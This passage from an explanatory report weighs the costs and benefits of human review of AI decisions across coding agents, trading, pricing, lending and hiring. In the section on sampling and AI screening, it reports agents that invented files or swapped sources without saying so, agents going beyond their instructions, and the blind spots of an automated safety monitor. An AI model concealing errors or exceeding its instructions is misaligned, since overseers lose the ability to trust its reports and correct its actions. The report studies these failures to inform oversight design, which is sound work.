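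Anthropic also measured d directly. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. At the lender, a fall in d from 50% to 5% would raise the break-even loss from $400 to $4,000, as would making the AI ten times more accurate. Both changes together would raise it to $40,000.

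The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes didn't change.

Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues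 adjusted for how much people used agents.

Some users stop approving individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps rather than 5%. They are moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when necessary, which needn't mean less control. But this shift has risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble that agents caused with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

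*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that frequent approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so an organisation shouldn't take it as a sign that staff trust the AI. Even a quick glance can pass the break-even test. If a glance costs 40 cents and catches 5% of errors, it breaks even at the same $400 loss as the $4 reading that catches half, but it lets through nearly twice as many errors.

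### Sampling, escalation and AI screening

Organisations can save money by reviewing only a sample of decisions. If the lender rechecks one loan in fifty, review averages 8 cents a loan instead of $4. Sampling works well for measuring q and detecting changes in it. It can also reveal a fault that affects many loans, though only after the lender has paid some of them out. But it is bad at finding rare errors. If one loan in 10,000 contains a serious mistake and the lender makes 100,000 loans a year, there will be about ten such mistakes, and a 2% sample has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

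Escalation sends people only the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain, which can make human review worth its cost again after the model improves. Suppose q is 0.2% overall, but half of the errors are among the 2% of loans with the least certain predictions. The error rate in that group is 5%, and with $2,000 at stake, each $4 review prevents $50 of losses on average. For a fixed number of reviews, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends choosing the cases that the model scores closest to 50%, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. That rule suits a lender only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a bad loan costs $2,000 and wrongly refusing a customer costs $200, the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above about 9%, so the doubtful cases are the ones near 9%.

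Escalation fails when the model is confident and wrong. A model trained during an economic boom may give high scores to thousands of borrowers who will all default in the next recession, and no clerk would see their files. The break-even rule treats L as a fixed amount per error, so it understates the danger of errors that happen at once. A lender that can absorb a hundred bad loans spread over ten years could fail if they all default in one month.

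The lender could also have a second AI system check every decision and pass only suspicious ones to a person. Anthropic's automated check works roughly this way, blocking risky commands and handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%. It did worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions, missing 17%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

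People add little if they miss the same things as the AI. The automated check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands the check blocked. Having a person review what the check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people saw only what the AI flagged, they wouldn't have seen the 116 at all.

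An AI reviewer can also check too little if it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had one AI model review short financial briefs drafted by another, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference.

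All three methods can miss concealed errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that couldn't complete a task invented files or replaced missing sources without saying so. If an agent invents an employer's reference, an auditor who samples that loan will find a complete file, and a model that relies on the reference will report high confidence. The auditor would have to phone the employer, which costs much more than reading the file. Anthropic's check looks only at the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent's explanations cannot influence it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

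## What has speed done to human decisions in trading and pricing?

A firm can lose a trade on a stock exchange by being a few millionths of a second late, which makes trading the clearest measured case of a contest too fast for people. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) timed that contest in London. According to the paper, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, but nearly all major markets have since become electronic. Investors gained on the whole because trading became cheaper.

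### How a firm picks off a stale price

A market maker is a firm that earns money by constantly offering to buy and sell. Suppose one offers to sell 1,000 units of a fund that tracks American shares, at £10.00 each. The price of a futures contract on the same shares then jumps in Chicago, so the fund is now worth £10.05, and everyone with a data feed can see it.

1. The £10.00 offer is out of date, or stale, but it stays open until the market maker cancels it.
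2. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel, while other firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.00.
3. The exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If a buy order comes first, that firm gets all 1,000 units and a gain of £50, which the market maker loses. If the cancellation comes first, the other firms get nothing.

Only the fastest buyer earns anything, and it earns the same whether it wins by a second or by a microsecond (a millionth of a second). A firm that waited for a person to act would lose every race of this kind, since people need about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal.

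The trade, known as latency arbitrage, takes no secret information and little judgment. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced it to the design of exchanges. Even if every firm saw the news at the same moment and owned the same equipment, an exchange that handles orders one by one would have to put somebody first. So firms keep paying for speed. They have bought microwave links between cities, built their algorithms into hardware and rented space next to exchanges and on their roofs. When they all speed up together, none gains on the others despite the expense, much as in the prisoner's dilemma between two lenders. Market makers also charge investors slightly more to cover their losses to latency arbitrage.

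Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with an auction about every tenth of a second, in which all orders from that interval compete on price. A ten-microsecond lead would then matter only when news broke in the last ten microseconds of an interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. This rule, applied to all traders, would remove most of the reward for speed, but a tenth of a second would still be too short for a person to approve each trade.

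### Timing the races in London

Ordinary market data show completed trades and changes in the offers, but not failed attempts to buy or cancel. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include those failed attempts, for 43 trading days in 2015. Aquilina and colleagues searched these 2.2 billion messages for races, moments when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price almost simultaneously and some succeeded while others failed.

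The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and a person takes at least 25,000 times as long to react. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% under the widest definition that Aquilina and colleagues tried. The average race was worth only about £2, but together races were worth roughly £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The global figure is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also measures the money firms race to win,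 not the money they waste on racing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading on demand by 17%.

Six firms won 82% of the races, but other participants remained active, posting 58% of the offers that racers took. In a model by Aquilina and colleagues, a slow firm loses every race over its own offers but can still break even because it earns enough from its other trades. The firm forgoes the profit from racing but can stay in the market, which is a milder penalty than the competitive-displacement argument predicts. This hardly helps human review, however, because firms outside the top six may also trade entirely by computer.

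### Faster sellers and higher prices

Online shops use software to react to each other too, but a slow shop can still make money. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the five could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. Identical products cost about 10% more at the daily retailer than at the fastest one, and about 30% more at the weekly ones. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not the main reason, although differences in customers could explain part of the gap.

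Their model shows how speed alone could produce it. Two shops with no costs sell similar goods, and each shop's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. A shop that takes its rival's price p as fixed earns most by charging (1 + p)/2. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose one shop can reprice instantly. The slower shop knows that its rival will answer any price p with (1 + p)/2. The slower shop's sales will therefore be 1 − p + (1 + p)/2, or (3 − p)/2, and its profit is highest when p is 1.5. It has less reason to cut its price than before, because the rival will also lower its price and the cut will attract fewer customers.

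| Pricing technology | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops equally fast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One shop can reprice halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| One shop can reprice instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The fast shop gains most, the slow shop gains a little, and customers fund both gains by paying higher prices. If the slow shop matched its rival's speed, both would go back to earning 1, so it is better off staying slow. In a simulation fitted to the medicine data, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with all five retailers setting prices at the same time.

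A large retailer sells thousands of products, and nobody approves each price. Instead, people write a pricing rule that software applies until they change it. A careless rule can push prices far off before anyone checks. Brown and MacKay describe a bookseller on Amazon that priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised the prices by about 27%, and the book reached nearly $24 million. A maximum price set in advance would have stopped the increase.

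Keeping managers away from prices can raise a firm's profits, apart from any savings in time or wages. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a seller whose software undercuts a rival as soon as the rival drops below a target price, so the rival keeps its price up. A manager who reset prices every week would be tempted to undercut the rival anyway for a quick gain, which would end the arrangement. A fixed rule removes that temptation. Customers can end up worse off than if the two sellers had colluded. The mechanism is still mostly theory, and MacKay said in WTOP's *What's ‘algorithmic coercion’* (2026) that the research had not explored which companies use the practice. The closest field evidence Brown and MacKay cite comes from German petrol stations, where prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. In places with only two stations, prices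 rose only if both had adopted the algorithms.

### From approving trades to setting limits

A firm that can't approve each order can still decide beforehand how much damage its computers may do. It can cap the size of an order or the total position, and have software block any order that would exceed a cap before it reaches the exchange. Its staff can keep a kill switch that disconnects a faulty system. Exchanges can also halt all trading. In the United States, a one-day fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index normally halts stock trading for fifteen minutes, which gives people enough time to find out what is going on.

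Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its limits didn't work. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, describes what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). When Knight updated the software that sends its orders to exchanges, a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disconnected this code from the counter that told it when an order was complete. When the market opened on August 1, the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for them. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, losing roughly $10 million a minute.

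Knight had people on the loop. Senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. The monitoring screen gave no alarm, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those too. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

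The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's failure. By the break-even rule for human review, a $500 check would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss in about 900,000 software updates. Careful human review can therefore still be a bargain when trades happen too fast for people to check, provided that people review the software before it runs. The SEC traced the failure to missing procedures and incomplete reviews. It made no finding that rivals had pushed the firm to cut corners, so the case shows how much a firm can lose when its limits are weak, but doesn't explain why firms have weak limits.

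American law had already required such limits. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange. Brokers must have controls designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. They must also review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Checking an order takes a little time, so a broker that skipped the check might beat its competitors to more trades, but because the rule applies to all of them, none can lawfully gain that advantage.

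The Knight case shows that a common rule also needs someone to enforce it. The firm's reviewers had confirmed that its existing controls worked but hadn't considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight later paid $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost, to settle what the SEC described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

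### Where else could speed push people out?

Trading is an extreme case for several reasons. The fastest firm takes the whole prize. An order is a short message that a computer can read and carry out at once, and the profit or loss appears within seconds, so firms can tune their software on millions of examples. Online prices are also easy for software to read and change, and feedback is quick, but a slower retailer keeps most of its customers. Lending is even less like trading. A lender can answer a few minutes late and still win the borrower, and it may wait years to learn whether the loan was good. Some military engagements may be closer to trading.

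AI agents built on language models take seconds or longer to work through a decision, so they would lose the London races as badly as people do. They are more likely to take over the slower decisions about what to buy and when, which people often still make. There is little evidence that this is happening. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents, but adds that many of the uses are in lower-risk areas. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and personal relationships are valuable, though traders have an interest in believing this.

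Amateur investors may be the first to hand their trading decisions to AI. Members of Congress have questioned the SEC about the safety of such trading since the brokerage Robinhood introduced AI trading tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, and notes that users are responsible for such errors. A cap on payment size would have prevented that error.

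Caps at each firm don't help if many firms' agents do the same thing at once. If fifty funds used similar agents that all sold on the same news, prices could collapse while every fund stayed within its own limits. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has raised this possibility and that the Bank is testing for such herding. In her June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden called on central banks to adapt quickly. Seers (2026) quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank is considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if AI systems went wrong. A firm that switched off its own agents in a crisis might lose trades to rivals that kept theirs running, but a market-wide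 halt would stop those rivals too.

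## Do firms gain when AI decides without human review?

Traders stopped approving each order because a person would have been too slow to compete. Most firms have more time, so their case for dropping human review depends on whether decisions are better or cheaper without it. Researchers have tested this in lending, hiring and pricing, but many of their studies compare a model with a person working alone. A lender, for example, usually has to choose between using the model alone and having a clerk check its decisions. A clerk who makes worse decisions than the model could still help if the two make different mistakes.

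*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tests in which people had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on its own. When people looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI did best without them. When they identified birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone.

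### Software against people

In the fairest test of software against people, a car lender randomly assigned 140,000 loan applications to software or to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020, *Rise of the Machines*). The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default, even though they carried higher interest rates. Both figures are relative, so if an underwriter's loan earned $1,000, the software's would earn $1,102.

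The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complicated ones, while the software's results stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider where an underwriter's interests were likely to differ from the lender's. These results contradict the argument, often made in defense of human underwriters, that they can handle the difficult cases.

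Profit per loan excludes the underwriters' wages, so the lender may have gained even more than the profit figures show. It also excludes any losses to refused applicants. No underwriter reviewed the software's decisions in the experiment, so it can't show whether review would have improved them.

*Discretion in Hiring*, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithms did better than judges at deciding which arrested people to hold before trial. Courts make no profit, so the gain is in accuracy. That gain is hard to check because a court never learns what the people it detained would have done if released.

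Software may lose its advantage when the economy changes suddenly. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. At Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services, applicants just above certain credit scores were more likely to get an automated decision than similar applicants just below. Before the pandemic, defaults did not differ significantly between the two kinds of loan. After it began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

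The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of the loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and crossing a cutoff raised the chance of an automated decision by only about eight percentage points. Khoei's method therefore scales up a small difference in defaults, and the estimate applies only to borrowers near a cutoff. A broader comparison supports the direction, since loans from lenders that automated every decision got worse in the pandemic relative to loans from lenders that used both methods. Khoei measured defaults, not profit, and lenders charged more for automated loans, which may have covered some of the losses.

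The human underwriters adapted by lending smaller amounts for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they also gave less weight to credit scores inflated by payment holidays and anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit. But lenders that used both human and automated underwriting sent only modestly more loans to human underwriters, because those underwriters were already busy and hiring took time.

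A lender may therefore have reason to keep human reviewers even if review loses money in an ordinary year. In the earlier break-even example, a $4 review loses $2 per loan once the model is wrong on only 0.2% of loans. If a crisis raised the error rate to 4%, the same review would prevent $40 of losses per loan. Review would then be worth its cost overall if at least one year in nineteen were a crisis. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs might let the reviewers go anyway.

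### Letting people overrule the AI

Studies of overruling are closer to the lender's choice because they start from the AI's recommendation and measure what people add to it. Hoffman and colleagues followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for job applicants. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but hiring managers could still hire anyone. Workers stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced the test.

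Hoffman and colleagues compared 445 managers, who hired about 91,000 people after testing began, and found that managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Managers whose rate of overruling was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, or roughly six days less, given a median stay of 99 days. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who overruled it most should have made the best hires. Early departures were expensive because workers spent their first several weeks in paid training, but Hoffman and colleagues didn't measure profit.

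The study wasn't an experiment, and its data didn't include job offers. If a manager's green applicants had all turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would have looked like overruling the test. But the pattern held up in other checks. When managers hired a red applicant first and a passed-over green applicant later, the green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones. Managers also didn't seem to be giving up longer stays in exchange for skill, since the people they hired against the test's advice produced no more per hour.

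The jobs were simple and repetitive, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and a manager's judgment may be more useful in other jobs. The study also compares managers who overruled the test more often with managers who overruled it less often. It suggests that some managers overruled the test too often, but it does not suggest that the firms should have let the test decide alone.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets most of Zalando's discounts, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can increase them. In the first experiment, which covered about 33,000 products and lasted 15 days, the company blocked managers' changes, without their knowledge, where it expected those changes to do worst. Prices rose by 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit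 rose by 237%. The profit figure is so high partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money, and 15 days is too short to show what became of the unsold clothes.

In the second experiment, Zalando blocked every price change that managers tried to make on about 650,000 products for 13 days. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not clearly change. Before the experiment, the company had ranked the changes by how the manager's expected profit margin compared with the algorithm's. Blocking the better half of the changes reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though the second estimate was too uncertain to be sure.

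Zalando would therefore do best to let its managers overrule the algorithm but use software to block their weakest changes. Managers know about new fashions that the algorithm hasn't detected, but many of their bad changes may come from setting the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each.

Other pricing studies also suggest that people help most when the software has little past data to learn from. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a trial at a car-parts retailer in which managers' overrides reduced profit overall, although the managers beat the software on products whose sales were still growing. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports that automated prices usually earn more, but people do better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

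### A lender that removed its loan officers and then hired new ones

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020. From 2021, an AI model decided every application with no human involvement. In mid-2023, the company kept the model but brought in new loan officers to make the final decisions.

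Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. Its model rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. According to the displacement argument, pressure to expand should push people out of decisions, but it led this company to bring them back.

An officer now reads the model's report, meets the applicant online for about half an hour, then decides. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' decisions earned less than the model's recommendations would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the money lent. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers improved on the model in 52% of cases. They did better when they used information that is hard to put into a model, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when the application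 was complicated, and in the half hour before dinner.

The loan officers may have been worth hiring for the extra lending, even if they added nothing to the profit on each loan. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved, so on its own it would have made only 39 of every 100. The average that shows the officers losing the company money doesn't count this extra lending as a gain. Chen and colleagues compare each loan with what it would have earned on the model's suggested terms, which the model produces even when it recommends a refusal. As a check, they also assume that the money for a refused loan would have gone to another borrower at the average interest rate. Neither comparison suits a company whose problem was that it approved too few loans.

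How a firm pays its reviewers also affects how much they improve decisions. In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging loan officers by how many of their loans defaulted as well as how many they approved. After that, personal connections harmed the officers' decisions less and their inside knowledge helped more, but complicated cases and fatigue did more harm.

An experiment with trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later, found a clearer benefit from human judgment, though it measured credit risk rather than profit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of the lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Chen and colleagues report that the lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk further, especially with private clients that had no social media accounts.

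### When AI advises and a person decides

Many organisations use AI only to advise a person, who then decides every case. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences in standard deviations using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

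| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (too uncertain to rule out zero) |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

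People did better at the tasks with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference. Combinations may do better at creative work because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Only three of the experiments divided a task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive but very uncertain.

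The comparison with the better of the two is harsh, because a firm has to choose between them before it knows which will do better. Most of these experiments were also artificial, and they measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, not profit. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. A clerk who lets most of the model's loan decisions stand and steps in only occasionally might do less harm, or less good. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks now probably belong in the last row of the table, where adding a person worsened results most.

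Making reviewers more sceptical may improve their decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, on loan officers who used AI recommendations. Encouraging them to evaluate the recommendations critically made their decisions more accurate and fairer.

Combining people and AI works better when they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* gives this as the reason mixed groups beat both doctors and AI systems on more than 2,100 written medical cases. Groups of several people and several AI systems did best, but few lenders could afford that for each loan. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, by contrast, people missed nearly everything the automated check had missed.

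AI can also take over a large part of a job and leave the decision to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment in which either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter interviewed 70,000 job applicants. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more of them started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days, so new hires were about as likely to stay as those interviewed by people. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

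The recruitment firm used AI to replace labour in the interviews but kept its human review. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from an AI interview as from a human one. The results show that a firm can gain from AI without letting it decide, though they measure hires and not whether the firm made more money. The slower review also gives managers a new reason to automate that step.

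### Which firms automate, and which results they publish

Firms in the same industry differ widely in how much they automate decisions. In Khoei's data on American car loans, Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on automated underwriting, Nissan Finance used people for more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank used people for all of them. Lenders' use of automation changed little between 2018 and 2022. Khoei suggests several reasons for keeping people, including close ties with car dealers and complicated deals that bundle a loan with insurance. Some lenders may also expect people to cope better in a crisis.

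Technology companies seem to be setting more limits on AI agents even as they use more of them. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports an October 2026 survey of technology-sector leaders by the consultancy KPMG. The share whose companies had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, while the share using agents reached 100%. The survey doesn't show that these companies had lost money by letting agents decide. They may have been writing down limits for the first time as they deployed agents, and such a large, fast rise could partly reflect a change in who answered. A company can also ban autonomous decisions in a few risky areas while dropping human review everywhere else.

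Published results probably make automation look better than it is for the average firm. Three of the Zalando study's four authors worked for Zalando, and a company that had lost money by excluding its managers from decisions would have had less reason to publish. Early adopters also differ from other firms. The employers that Hoffman and colleagues studied had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, and Hoffman and colleagues accept that firms less open to new technology might gain less. Publication bias can also favour human involvement. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that journals would favour studies in which people and AI did better together, yet the studies they reviewed still showed an average loss from combining the two.

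The profit figures above come from software that scores borrowers or sets prices. A typical mistake there means one bad loan or one unsold coat, but an AI agent on a long task can make a single mistake that spoils every later step. Blake warns that an agent that misreads one instruction could corrupt dozens of databases before any alarm is raised. Today's agents are far more capable than the software in these studies, but firms also trust them with longer and more consequential work. The gains from leaving them unreviewed could therefore be larger or smaller than the 10% that a car lender gained.

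## Do markets drive out firms that keep humans in charge?

If a lender earns 10% more on each loan by letting software decide, its rivals can still carry on lending with human reviewers. Human review becomes less common only if the extra profit brings the lender more capital or customers, or if rivals copy it. Economists call the first process market selection, in which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close. The competitive-displacement argument depends on market selection, because a firm that earns less but never shrinks can keep its human reviewers indefinitely.

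### Selection without anyone choosing

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that managers cannot maximise profit when they don't know what will happen, but that markets still select among firms. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road. Likewise, firms that make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and firms that make losses disappear.

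An industry can change even if none of its firms do. Alchian imagined that wages rise and every businessman says he has kept the same workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Human review of loans could shrink in the same way, even if every lender truthfully reports that its policy hasn't changed.

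A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so expensive human reviewers don't put a lender at a disadvantage if every other lender has them too. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman made a stronger claim, that natural selection among firms helps to justify treating them as profit maximisers (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). If he was right, any human check that costs a firm more than it saves should eventually disappear. Sidney Winter examined the claim in a 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

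In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) simulate firms that follow routines, or habitual ways of working. In each round, firms produce, the market sets prices, and profitable firms expand. Firms also look for better methods, partly by copying competitors. Having a clerk sign every loan would be a routine in this sense. Nelson compares these routines to genes in *Theorizing About Economic Change*, but a firm can change its routines, so a lender can stop requiring the clerk's signature.

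### Three ways for human review to disappear

Lenders with human reviewers may shrink and close, or they may stay open and drop review as their rivals have. Investors may also fund lenders that never had reviewers, including new ones.

Copying is probably the fastest of these, because no firm has to fail first. It is also hard to detect, so someone who counted only bankruptcies could conclude that markets weren't eliminating human oversight even as most lenders abandoned it.

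Firms can also copy the wrong practices. Alchian thought managers imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how long luck can last. In the example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have been ahead the whole time by chance. A lender that thrives for ten years without reviewers may also be lucky, but its rivals would have trouble telling whether it was.

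### How fast would overseen firms lose ground?

Suppose firms with human oversight grow more slowly than firms without it, by d per year. After t years, the ratio of their market share to the other firms' share has fallen to e^(−dt) of its starting value, so the ratio halves every 0.69/d years.

| Growth gap, d | Time for the ratio to halve | Time for overseen firms to fall from 90% to 10% of the market |
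|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 879 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 220 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 88 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 22 years |

The displacement argument is therefore alarming at 20% and almost irrelevant at 0.5%, since technology and law will change many times in 879 years.

The size of d depends partly on the cost of review. Suppose each one-year loan ties up $200 of a lender's own money and earns $20 before the cost of review, and the lender reinvests all its profit. Without review, the lender grows by 10% a year. A $4 review that catches nothing reduces growth to 8%, so d is 2%. If the review instead prevents $2 of losses per loan, as in the earlier example of a very accurate model, d is 1% and the ratio takes about 70 years to halve.

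In this example, reinvested profit alone couldn't produce a 20% gap. A lender that spent all its profit on review would stop growing but not shrink, so it would fall behind by 10% a year. To fall behind faster, it would have to lose money or customers.

Price competition can make a lender that pays for human review lose money or customers. If lenders without reviewers cut their charges until they earn only $3 a loan, a lender that matches their price and pays for review loses $1 a loan. The gap in growth is still 2%, but the loss gives the lender's owners a good reason to stop the reviews or close the business without waiting 35 years. If the lender keeps its old price, borrowers who compare offers will leave. Borrowers may also leave if review makes them wait.

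New entrants and outside investors can also speed the shift toward lenders with fewer staff. Where it is easy to start a lender with a rented AI model and few staff, new firms can take customers without first laying anyone off. If one lender earns 10% and another earns 8%, an investor may immediately double the first lender's capital, which would otherwise take about seven years of reinvested profit.

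Imitation speeds up the decline further. If 10% of overseen lenders drop review each year, the ratio halves in less than six years even when d is only 2%. In that case, most of the change comes from managers' decisions, which are easier to reverse than a firm's closure.

### How strongly markets select in practice

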